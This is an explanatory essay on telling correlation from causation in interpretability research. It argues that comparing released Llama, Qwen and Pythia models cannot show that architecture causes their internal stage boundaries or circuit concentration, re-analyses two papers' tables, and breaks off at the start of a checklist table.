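# Correlation and causation in interpretability: how to establish that a model's architecture causes its internal structure or behaviour

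## What an architecture claim says and why a correlation does not prove it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of it concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict how a text continues. When researchers find a pattern inside these models, they often attribute it to the network's design, or architecture. For example, *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Xu, 2025) compared eight released models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families and concluded that the boundaries between stages of processing are "determined overwhelmingly by architecture family". This is an architecture claim, a claim that models with design A have internal structure Y because of A.

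A language model is a stack of layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer updates the list of numbers that stands for each token. In most current models, the layers contain attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The architecture is the design that developers fix before training: the kinds, number and width of the layers, and the type of attention they use. Training from scratch starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) and changes them step by step, over billions or trillions of tokens, to improve the model's predictions.

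The training recipe is everything besides the architecture that shapes the trained model. It includes the data, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the number of training tokens, the optimizer that updates the weights, the learning rate that sets the size of the updates, and the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models that one developer releases under one name form a model family. They usually share both an architecture and much of a recipe, so a difference between two families could come from either.

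### Two causal questions

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that seems to track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The component question is whether this head affects what this model writes. To test this, the researcher can switch the head off, which is a simple form of ablation, and see whether the model begins to produce "the keys is on the table". The experiment reruns an existing network with one part changed.

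The design question is whether some architectural choice, such as the number of heads per layer, makes training produce a head of that kind. Varying the design requires training another model from scratch, because nothing done to the finished model changes the design it had during training.

Whether a component affects the output (the component question) and whether the architecture causes that component to form (the design question) can have different answers. A head may matter a great deal to the output but form because of the data, so that other architectures trained on the same text would develop something equivalent. An architecture may also reliably produce a structure that has no effect on the output. To answer the component question, a researcher averages over many prompts run through one network. The design question requires averaging over training runs, so each trained model is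 one observation, however many prompts it processes.

### The formal statement

Write A for the architecture, with a0 and a1 for two particular designs, R for the training recipe, and Y for a score of how strongly some internal structure shows up in the trained model. E[ ] stands for an average, and the upright bar means "among models with". A comparison of released models gives the observed contrast:

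E[Y | A=a1] − E[Y | A=a0]

An architecture claim concerns another quantity:

E[Y | do(A=a1)] − E[Y | do(A=a0)]

The "do" means that somebody sets A from outside and does not merely find it at that value. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain the operator with a system of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value in terms of its causes. For released models a plausible system is:

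- A = f(developer)
- R = g(developer)
- Y = h(A, R, seed)

"Developer" covers a company's budget, data, habits and release date, and the seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. To carry out do(A=a1), we replace the equation for A with A = a1 and leave the other equations unchanged. The recipe is still the one the developer would have chosen anyway. Selecting the released models that have A = a1 is a different operation, because it selects the developers who chose a1, along with their recipes.

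The recipe is therefore a confounder. It varies with the architecture and also affects the outcome, so an observer can mistake its effect for the architecture's. Wang and colleagues use the standard example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so the employment gap between participants and others overstates the programme's effect.

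There is some direct evidence that the training recipe can change internal structure. *Double Trouble* (2026) kept one architecture of 310 million parameters and added a second language to the training data. This changed where English concepts fell along fixed contrasts of meaning inside the model by more than changing the seed did in English-only runs. The architecture was constant, so it cannot have produced the difference. However, each bilingual condition had only one seed, and the paper did not test whether the model's output changed.

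If each recipe came with both architectures, we could easily remove the confounding by taking the difference between a1 and a0 within each recipe and averaging over recipes. The raw contrast instead compares the average result for a1 with the average for a0, each taken only over the recipes that came with that architecture.

"a1" also has to mean one definite thing. Wang and colleagues cite the effect of obesity on heart disease as a classic example of an ill-defined treatment. People reach a body mass index above 30 in different ways, and these may affect the heart differently. A family name such as "Llama" is ill-defined in the same way. It covers depth, width, attention type and other choices, some of which change between versions, so "the effect of the Llama architecture" does not specify a single intervention until someone says which choice changes and what replaces it.

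### Two cells out of four

Take the smallest possible case, with invented numbers. There are two architectures and two recipes, and each developer has released one model.

| | Recipe r0 | Recipe r1 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture a0 | 10 | no model |
| Architecture a1 | no model | 35 |

The observed contrast is 25 points. How much of it belongs to the architecture depends on the empty cells. Let u be the score that a1 would get with recipe r0, and v the score that a0 would get with recipe r1. Changing only the architecture, starting from the model that scored 10, adds u − 10. Changing only the recipe adds v − 10. The interaction is whatever is left over when both change together, which comes to 45 − u − v. These three quantities add up to 25 for every u and v, so the two released models put no limit on either. Some of the possibilities:

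| u (a1 with r0) | v (a0 with r1) | Architecture alone | Recipe alone | Interaction | Average effect of do(A) over both recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 35 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | −5 | 30 | 0 | −5 |

The last column gives equal weight to the two recipes. Every row fits the released models perfectly, including the bottom one, where a1 weakens the structure and the recipe strengthens it by more. Measuring the two models more carefully, or collecting more models of the same two kinds, would make the 10 and the 35 more precise but would not show which row is correct. Zhang and colleagues have the same problem in their theory, where a boundary's position is an architecture term plus a training term. They concede that the two are "not jointly identifiable from a single observation".

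Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. It requires every level of the treatment to have some chance of occurring with every combination of confounders. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes cases where a combination is impossible (a person born without a uterus cannot have a hysterectomy) from cases where it could occur but is rare or absent in the data. The empty cells here are mostly the second kind. Nobody has trained a1 with recipe r0, although nothing prevents it, and filling that cell means training the model.

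*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) does this with 18 small models. It compares three designs, each trained with the same six seeds: a transformer (the usual attention-based design), Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). All three used one tokenizer and received the same text at the same steps. That fills a whole column of the table, with six runs per cell.

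*Physics of Language Models* (2026) likewise kept data order, seed, tokenizer, depth and width the same across models of a given size. It also tested the models before any post-training, which could itself cause a difference. It warns that at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, architectural differences can nearly disappear once every model is carefully tuned. A gap between two released models of that size might therefore come mostly from tuning.

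A full table can still mislead if the cells differ in something nobody meant to vary. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) removed some position-related terms from a model's attention to test whether this changed the benefit of one way of presenting the data over another. The first estimate of this interaction was −0.69. But 53 of the 140 blocks of weights that the two architectures had in common had started from different values. The seed was the same, but the program drew its random numbers in a different order when it built the smaller network. Copying the starting weights across changed the estimate to +0.07, with an interval that included zero. The reduced architecture still performed worse overall after this correction.

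### Pearl's three levels

The observed contrast and the "do" contrast belong to different levels of a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association (what does seeing X tell me about Y?), intervention (what happens to Y if I do X?) and counterfactuals (given what did happen, what would have happened had X been different?). Information from one level does not answer questions at a higher one. For example, sales records show that people who buy toothpaste often buy floss, but they do not show what customers would do if the shop doubled its prices. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels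 undetermined. Moving up a level takes assumptions about how the system works, or an experiment.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the levels to interpretability in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their example is refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. The middle column below follows their account, and the right-hand column applies the same levels to architecture.

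| Level | Component question | Design question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Do released models with a1 have more of structure Y? |
| Intervention | Does overwriting those activations change how often the model refuses? | Does training with a1 instead of a0 change Y on average? |
| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | Would this particular model have had less of Y if its developer had used a0? |

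Activations are the numbers a layer computes while the model reads a prompt. If they predict refusal, Joshi and colleagues accept the conclusion that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting the activations changes the refusal rate, then intervening there has an effect under the tested conditions. This does not show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, since other pathways might also produce refusals. Claims at the counterfactual level also require a model of what stays fixed in the individual case, which ordinary patching experiments do not supply.

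Their list of things to intervene on consists of inputs, activations, representations and weights, which all belong to an already trained network. It does not include architecture. An ablation study is therefore interventional evidence about what a component does, but only one more observation of a released model when the question is what the architecture causes. A paper can contain careful experiments and still have only a correlation to support its claim about architecture.

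Architecture claims belong at the middle level, and it is probably wise to leave them there. The counterfactual version requires the same run with a different architecture, and the mismatched weights in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* suggest that "the same run" is hard to define. Two architectures may not have the same set of weights to start from.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how authors word their claims. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of the method behind it. In 53.5% of the claims with a valid score, the wording could suggest more than the method supports. The figure falls to 47% if one excuses habits of phrasing such as "the circuit". Seven language models annotated the claims and agreed only moderately, and people checked 12 of the papers. The sample was not random, and the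 team asks readers not to treat the result as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

### How often authors state their assumptions

Any causal conclusion from this evidence depends on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data determine the causal quantity. In the two-by-two table, one such assumption would be that the recipe makes no difference, either alone or in combination with the architecture. If that is true, all 25 points are due to the architecture.

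Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether authors state the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. In a first audit of ten papers, none had a section devoted to these assumptions, six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five of the ten offered a validation metric instead, and three more did so with caveats. Typically, an author reports that ablating a component changes the output and treats this as proof that the component is the mechanism. That conclusion assumes that no parallel pathway carries the same information, which measuring the size of the effect does not test.

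In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. Again, no paper had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 used a validation metric in place of an assumption, depending on how strictly one resolves the coders' disagreements.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. For the 30, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Abstracts seldom mention a section on assumptions, so the zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than the zero out of ten, which rests on a search of the main texts. Agreement between coders was also low. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a metric for them. Lin and Liu do not treat the counts as estimates for the whole field. The audit also covered methods that address the component question, such as patching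 and probing, so it has no direct bearing on how authors handle architecture claims.

But their remedy is easy to apply to architecture claims. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what changes if an assumption fails. For the claim about Llama and Qwen, the list would have to include, roughly, the assumption that no difference between the two families in data, tokenizer, training length or post-training substantially affects where the boundaries fall. Writing this assumption down lets others question and test it.

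## Reading a comparison between model families: two worked cases

Many claims about the effects of architecture rest on comparisons between families of released models, and readers can often test them against the paper's own tables. Two recent papers publish enough detail to try this. Zhang and colleagues located stages of processing in Llama and Qwen models, and they attribute the difference between the families to architecture. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) does the same for a difference between Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a model family that the non-profit EleutherAI trained for research.

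### Stage boundaries in Llama and Qwen

Zhang and colleagues theorize that the layers of a language model fall into three successive stages. The local stage handles words and simple grammar, the intermediate stage builds up syntax and meaning, and the global stage connects distant parts of a text. The early boundary is the layer where the intermediate stage begins, and the late boundary is the layer where the global stage begins.

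To find these boundaries, the team looked for layers where processing changes abruptly. They used three signals, each of which compares a layer with the next:

- The geometry signal is 1 − CKA. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers arrange the same texts in the same way, with the same ones close together and the same ones far apart. It equals 1 when the arrangements match, so the signal rises when they differ.
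- The probe signal uses seven probes, small classifiers that try to read properties such as parts of speech from a layer's activations. The signal is the relative change in their average score.
- The attention signal is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ) between the attention patterns of the two layers.

The fused curve is a weighted sum of the three signals, with weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. An algorithm then picks prominent peaks at least three layers apart. It found exactly two peaks in every model on 3,631 paragraphs of Wikipedia text.

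| Model | Layers | Early boundary | 95% interval (layers) | Late boundary | 95% interval (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | layer 10 (31.3%) | 2–24 | layer 23 (71.9%) | 8–30 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | layer 15 (37.5%) | 3–29 | layer 28 (70.0%) | 11–37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layer 13 (40.6%) | 2–24 | layer 26 (81.3%) | 9–30 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | layer 28 (35.0%) | 3–62 | layer 55 (68.8%) | 16–76 |
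| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | layer 2 (6.3%) | 3–23 | layer 12 (37.5%) | 9–30 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | layer 2 (5.0%) | 2–2 | layer 9 (22.5%) | 6–8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | layer 7 (25.0%) | 2–21 | layer 24 (85.7%) | 9–26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | layer 4 (8.3%) | 3–36 | layer 28 (58.3%) | 12–45 |

The early boundary falls at 31–41% of the depth in Llama and at 5–25% in Qwen, so the two ranges do not overlap. The late boundary falls at 23–86% in Qwen, a range that includes all four Llama models.

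Zhang and colleagues measure the scatter within each family by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In Llama it is 0.095 for the early boundary and 0.067 for the late one, and in Qwen it is 0.726 and 0.465. Under their theory, positions should be stable where architecture dominates strongly and may scatter where it dominates weakly. But they used the same eight models to sort the families into strong and weak and then to confirm the theory, so either result would have fitted. In an appendix they describe a better procedure, which classifies a family from some of its models and then predicts the boundaries in others.

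They also measured brittleness by adding random noise to all the layers of one stage and recording how much the model's writing changed on five metrics, such as grammar errors and variety of vocabulary. The local stage scored 1.479 per layer in Llama-2-13B and 0.003 in Qwen2.5-14B, a ratio of 493. They conclude from all these results that architecture family matters far more than training configuration, which matters far more than size.

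### How well the data locate the boundaries

Zhang and colleagues used a bootstrap to calculate the intervals in the table, repeating the detection on 1,000 random redraws of the data and recording where the boundaries fell. In seven of the eight models, the intervals are 17 to 60 layers wide, or 61–75% of the network. The early boundary could lie anywhere from layer 2 to layer 24 in Llama-2-7B and from layer 3 to layer 23 in Qwen1.5-7B, so the two models could have it in the same place.

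Two of the estimates lie outside their own intervals. The early boundary of Qwen1.5-7B is at layer 2, but its interval starts at layer 3. The late boundary of Qwen1.5-14B is at layer 9, but its interval ends at layer 8. This can happen when a curve has several peaks of similar height and a small change in the data makes the algorithm pick a different one. Zhang and colleagues instead take the wide intervals as a sign that the transitions are "physically diffuse". If they are right, a single layer number describes the transition poorly, and comparing such numbers between families is less informative.

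The separate signals also give reason for doubt. Each of them yields its own position for the early boundary, and none of them separates the families:

| Early boundary according to | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry signal alone | 4–19% | 5–11% |
| Probe signal alone | 4–38% | 17–38% |
| Attention signal alone | 5–31% | 8–28% |
| Fused curve | 31–41% | 5–25% |

In every Llama model, the fused boundary is at or beyond the latest of the three single-signal positions, while in three of the four Qwen models it is at the earliest. In Llama-3-70B, the oddest case, the three signals place the early boundary at layers 3, 3 and 4, but the fused boundary is at layer 28, which is where the attention signal alone places the late boundary. The clean gap between the families therefore depends heavily on which of several candidate peaks the algorithm selects.

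A different definition of the stages can reverse the order of the families. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) studied how models solve mathematical word problems. The first stage, in which a model strips away the story around the numbers, ends at 26–28% of the depth in a Llama model and a model from Google's open Gemma family, but at 48% in Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang and colleagues put the end of the first stage at 8.3% in a Qwen model of that size. Both results could be right, since the two studies define the stages differently, but it is not generally true that Qwen finishes its first stage early.

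The noise experiment included a control to test whether the detected boundaries mark anything real. In 20 trials per model, the team drew boundaries at random and injected noise into the resulting segments. Comparing these with the detected boundaries gave p = 1.00 in all eight models. Zhang and colleagues blame low statistical power, which they estimate at from under 5% to about 70% depending on the model, and they list the causal role of the boundaries as unconfirmed.

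Low power can explain large p-values, but not a value of exactly 1.00 in every model. In Qwen1.5-14B, the detected boundaries had a total effect of 3.058, while random ones averaged 1.312. If p is the share of random trials with at least as large an effect, a value of 1.00 would mean that every random trial reached 3.058, which is impossible if they averaged 1.312. The test or its reporting probably contains an error. In three of the models, random boundaries did more damage on average than the detected ones.

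### What the ratios compare

Zhang and colleagues write that the variation across families is "5–9× larger" than the variation within them, citing their table of boundary positions. That table gives coefficients of variation only within families. Dividing Qwen's by Llama's gives 0.726/0.095 = 7.6 for the early boundary and 0.465/0.067 = 6.9 for the late one. Both ratios fall within the quoted range, so the figure may come from this calculation. If so, it compares the scatter within one family to the scatter within the other and does not measure variation across families.

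The cross-family coefficient calculated from the eight positions is 0.59 for the early boundary and 0.33 for the late one. These are about six and five times Llama's coefficients, but only 0.8 and 0.7 times Qwen's. Whether variation across families exceeds variation within them therefore depends on which family is used for comparison.

A standard split of the variance avoids that choice. Family membership accounts for about 80% of the variance in the early boundary and 29% in the late one. So the families differ substantially in the early boundary, at least as measured by the fused curve. But "family" covers everything Meta and Alibaba did differently, including the recipe.

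The 493-fold ratio divides the highest of eight scores by the lowest:

| Llama model | Local brittleness | Qwen model | Local brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.402 | Qwen1.5-7B | 0.043 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.479 | Qwen1.5-14B | 0.012 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.157 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.137 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.090 | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.003 |

Scores vary about 46-fold within Qwen and about 16-fold within Llama. Qwen2.5-7B is more brittle than Llama-3-70B. The families' typical scores (their geometric means) differ by a factor of 14, less than the spread within either family. The abstract's claim that the gap between families "dwarfs any within-family or scale-driven variation" holds only because the 493-fold figure compares extreme scores rather than typical ones.

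Brittleness also depends on the scale of a model's activations, which need not affect what the model does. Llama and Qwen layers normalise their input, meaning that they rescale it to a standard size before using it. Suppose that someone multiplied everything the layers pass along by ten. The output would stay practically the same, but noise of a fixed size would now be ten times smaller in comparison. Two models that compute the same function can therefore have very different brittleness. The theory of Zhang and colleagues contains this dependence explicitly:

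γ ∝ β / ‖Z‖²

Here γ is the brittleness of a stage, β is how strongly the stage compresses information, and ‖Z‖ is the size of its activations. By this formula, activations 22 times as large would produce a 493-fold ratio even if compression were the same. Scaling the noise to each model's activations would remove the problem.

The evidence against an effect of size is also weak. Across the eight models, the correlation between parameter count and the early boundary is 0.168 (p = 0.691). Zhang and colleagues say this rules out a steady size effect, but by their own power table, a test with eight models has only a 27% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

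### Two models with the same dimensions

Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B both have 32 layers, but the early boundary is at 31.3% in one and 6.3% in the other. Zhang and colleagues define architecture as "attention heads, depth, FFN width", where the FFN is the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts a configuration file with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B. The corresponding Hugging Face file for Qwen1.5-7B has the same ones:

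| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 | 32 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 32 | 32 |
| Width | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward width | 11,008 | 11,008 |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 | 151,936 |
| Early boundary | 31.3% | 6.3% |

Architecture in this sense cannot explain the gap, because the two models share it. The theory gives a boundary's relative position as ρ = ρ^A + δ, where ρ^A is the architecture term and δ is the training term. Since ρ^A is the same for both models, subtracting one equation from the other leaves δ(Llama) − δ(Qwen) = 25 percentage points, so under this formula the whole gap comes from training. The pair is also a problem for the distinction between strong and weak dominance. The theory treats strong dominance as a property of the architecture, A, so if Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B have the same A, it cannot dominate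 strongly in one and weakly in the other.

Zhang and colleagues could reply that their definition is too narrow, because the two designs differ in some details. Both use rotary position encoding, which gives the attention heads information about how far apart two tokens are. Its base, a constant that sets how quickly the encoding changes with distance, is 10,000 in a Hugging Face copy of Llama-2-7B and 1,000,000 in Qwen1.5-7B. Qwen also adds bias terms, which are learned constants, when it computes queries, keys and values. Either difference might affect attention enough to move a boundary. But a claim about the rotary base is much more specific than a claim about "architecture family", and it would need its own test. Data, tokenizer and post-training also remain possible explanations.

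A larger pair shows much the same thing. Documentation hosted by Mintlify lists 40 attention heads for Llama-2-13B, each with its own keys and values, and a Hugging Face configuration lists the same arrangement for Qwen1.5-14B. Both models have 40 layers, but the early boundary is at 37.5% in Llama-2-13B and 5.0% in Qwen1.5-14B.

The two models in each pair have nearly the same architecture but different training recipes, so each pair occupies a single row of the two-by-two table. If the gap is real, most of it probably comes from the recipe. The intervals for the 7B pair overlap, so the gap could also be an artifact of unstable peak detection, in which case there is no difference to attribute to architecture.

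Between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, the 7B model went from 32 layers to 28 and the 14B model from 40 to 48, and the boundaries moved a long way. But the training data also grew from about 3 trillion to about 18 trillion tokens, and the post-training changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that "causal attribution requires controlled ablations beyond the present study", by which they mean retrained variants. The same caveat applies to the comparison between Llama and Qwen, which differ in at least as many ways at once.

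### Eight models, two families

The early boundary still separates four Llama models from four Qwen models perfectly. A permutation test shuffles the labels to find how likely this would be by chance. There are 70 ways to give the label "Llama" to four of eight models, and only two of them produce a complete separation (all the Llama positions higher, or all of them lower). So p = 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

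But that test is valid only if somebody could have assigned an architecture to each model separately. Each developer chose a basic design for a whole family, whose members also share much of a recipe. The family is therefore the unit of assignment, and the comparison has only one family on each side. There are two ways to assign two labels to two families, and both separate the families completely. The p-value is therefore 1 whatever the measurements are, so the test can't provide evidence that architecture has an effect.

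The comparison needs more families, because adding models from the same two would not help. With two families per architecture, the smallest possible p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. With three it is 0.10, and with four it is 0.03. So this kind of comparison needs about eight families, four per architecture, before chance alone becomes an unlikely explanation. Even then, architecture could correlate with some feature of the recipe.

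Counting models when one should count families is an example of what ecologists call pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of one metre in a lake or at ten. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and finds a significant difference. This shows that the two spots differ, but not that depth is the reason, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the models correspond to the bags and the families to the spots. Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

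Some recent studies of language models take families into account. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) examines what predicts a model's mathematical ability in different languages. Its statistical model includes a separate term for each family, which absorbs whatever the family's members have in common, such as data, tokenizer and post-training, so that a family with many models does not count as many independent observations. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) uses family terms for the same reason and warns that leaving them out makes confidence intervals too narrow. But family terms do not help when a comparison has only one family per architecture, because the family term and the architecture effect then describe the same contrast and no calculation can separate them.

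With more families, one can at least ask whether differences follow the architecture. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 models from ten families, including transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks. For each layer, it measured how strongly each of 12 linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause, determined which sentences had similar representations. It then compared these profiles across models.

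Within a family, the measured features best explained a model's representations at about the same relative depth regardless of model size, and that depth differed between families. This supports Zhang and colleagues' general observation that internal organisation is characteristic of a family. However, the best predictor of similarity between two models was how close their release dates were, followed by whether they belonged to the same family. The broad class of architecture added little once the analysis included these two factors. A middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, resembled a layer of the state-space model Mamba-790M much more than it resembled a layer of Qwen3-4B, another transformer.

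This evidence is also correlational. Jalouzot and colleagues use release date as a proxy for many things that changed together over the years, including the type of attention and normalisation, so release date may partly reflect finer architectural choices. But a difference between model families is clearly a poor basis for concluding that architecture caused it, even as a rule of thumb.

*ADEPT* (2025) uses wording that better suits this kind of evidence. It found the most important layers concentrated near the bottom of Qwen models and spread more widely in Llama3-8B, and it suggests that the cause may be architecture, pre-training data or "other modeling choices".

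### Grouped-query attention in Qwen2.5 and Pythia

Venkatesh makes a more specific claim than Zhang and colleagues, because it concerns one design choice. Pythia uses multi-head attention, in which each head computes its own queries, keys and values. A head compares its query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine which ones to attend to, then copies those tokens' values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory when the model runs. According to Venkatesh, the grouped design produces more concentrated circuits, where a circuit is the set of components that carries out a particular task.

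The study tests three models from each family on three tasks:

- Name tracking: in "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification.
- Repetition: in a random sequence where A was followed by B, the model should predict B when A comes up again. Heads that do this are known as induction heads.
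- Factual recall: the model should complete statements such as "The capital of France is".

Venkatesh ranked the heads by importance and removed them one after another until the model had lost 80% of its performance on the task. A small number of removals indicates a concentrated circuit.

| Removals for 80% damage | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Name tracking | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
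| Repetition | over 20 / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Facts that the individual model knows | 135 / 36 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Facts that all three models in the family know | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Qwen2.5 needs fewer removals in every row, but we can learn little about concentration from three of the four Pythia-160M entries. That model could not do the repetition task even before any heads were removed, and the 135 removals for each set of facts are nearly all of its 144 heads. The figure of 1 for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B is also uncertain, since the main text gives eight elsewhere.

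The test of factual recall differed between the two families. Venkatesh gave Pythia plain sentences to complete, but used a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5 because it reliably elicits facts from models with some instruction training. Even within a single model, the circuit for answering questions may differ from the one for completing sentences. The facts also differed, with 84 that all three Pythia models recall and 230 that all three Qwen2.5 models recall.

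### Removing a shared head is a larger cut

The more serious difficulty is that one removal disables more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Venkatesh removes a head by setting its values to zero, which disables only that head in Pythia. In Qwen2.5, a group of query heads shares the same values, so zeroing them disables the whole group: seven heads in the 0.5B and 7B models and six in the 1.5B model. One removal therefore disables half of the attention heads in a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only one in sixteen in a layer of Pythia-1.4B.

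The list of the most important heads fits this account. For name tracking in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top five are heads 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 of layer 0, which all share one key-value head. The top five also share a key-value head in each of the other two Qwen models, but in Pythia they are spread across several layers. If zeroing any one of the heads that share a key-value head has the same effect as zeroing any other, the top five entries for each Qwen model are effectively the same ablation listed five times.

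One can restate the results in terms of the number of query heads silenced. For repetition, this gives a range, because the six removals in the larger Qwen models could involve from two to six different key-value heads.

| Query heads silenced for 80% damage | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tracking | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Repetition | 22 | 12–36 | 28 | 14–42 |
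| Facts that the individual model knows | 36 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Facts that all three models in the family know | 50 | 6 | 93 | 7 |

The order of the families reverses for name tracking, and the difference between them may disappear for repetition. But Qwen2.5 remains far more concentrated for facts that every model in the family can recall, so the larger cut does not explain all of the difference.

The query head may not be the right unit either. Some of the silenced heads in a group may contribute nothing to the task, in which case the recount exaggerates the size of the Qwen circuits. A better comparison would remove the same kind of unit in both designs. Without any training, one could zero the output of a single query head in Qwen2.5, leaving the shared values intact for the others, or remove heads in groups of six or seven in Pythia.

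It is also unclear what the large cuts in Qwen2.5 damage. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the key-value head whose removal does the most harm is in layer 0, the first layer, and within each model it is the same head for name tracking and factual recall. Removing it from the 1.5B model leaves factual accuracy at 1.7%. Venkatesh interprets this as a bottleneck in the circuit, but the head may do some basic processing that everything later depends on, in which case removing it would ruin almost any task. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle of the network, which did no harm, but this does not show what is special about a cut in the first layer. Measuring how much the same cut harms the prediction of ordinary text would help distinguish the two explanations.

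The same problem can affect any measure that counts parts, because an architectural choice often changes what counts as a part. The boundary detection method of Zhang and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. It requires peaks to be at least three layers apart, which is 11% of the depth of a 28-layer model but 4% of the depth of an 80-layer one. Before asking whether an architecture caused a difference in a measure, researchers should check whether the measure would differ between two models with different architectures that had learned the same thing.

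### The argument from parsimony

The main weakness of the comparison is that it cannot fully separate architecture from training, since the families also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges this in the limitations section, although the results section ends with "Architecture drives this difference". Venkatesh calls grouped-query attention "the most parsimonious explanation" and says that isolating its effect would require matched models trained with and without it.

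The parsimony argument has some force because one design feature would explain a pattern that appears in three different tasks and at three sizes. The mechanism is also plausible, since heads that share values have less freedom to do separate jobs. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) adds some support from a related design, multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values into one small shared representation. In the model it examined, the induction heads are all in layer 12, whereas earlier work on multi-head attention had found them in several layers. The paper hypothesizes that the shared representation causes this difference.

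But a difference in training would be just as simple an explanation. Qwen2.5 was trained on about 18 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion, and sixty times as much data could easily affect all three tasks. The designs also differ in more than attention. For example, Pythia's layers run attention and the feed-forward network in parallel, while Qwen2.5's run them in sequence. Parsimony is a good reason to test grouped-query attention first, but it does not make the other explanations less likely.

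The concentration also varies in ways that attention type does not explain. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both have two key-value heads per layer, but the most important cut for name tracking is in layer 23 of the smaller model and layer 0 of the larger one. For facts that each model can recall, Pythia-6.9B requires 4 removals, compared with 36 for Pythia-1.4B, although both use multi-head attention.

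The simplest explanation may be that each removal in Qwen2.5 takes out more of the model. The architecture would then affect the measurement rather than what the model learned. Matched models alone would not settle the matter, because zeroing shared values would still disable more heads in the grouped-query model. The experiment Venkatesh asks for therefore also needs to remove the same amount from both designs.

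## Getting more out of released models before training anything

A researcher with no training budget can still test claims about architecture on released models. The steps below are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

### Step 1: List what else differs

Configuration files and technical reports usually disclose at least part of a training recipe. For each difference between the models, the researcher should write down how it could produce the pattern without any help from the architecture. An entry such as "different data" is too vague to suggest a check. Suppose the pattern is that the first stage of processing ends earlier in one family than in another. The list might then look like this:

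| Difference | How it could end the first stage earlier | A check that needs no training |
|---|---|---|
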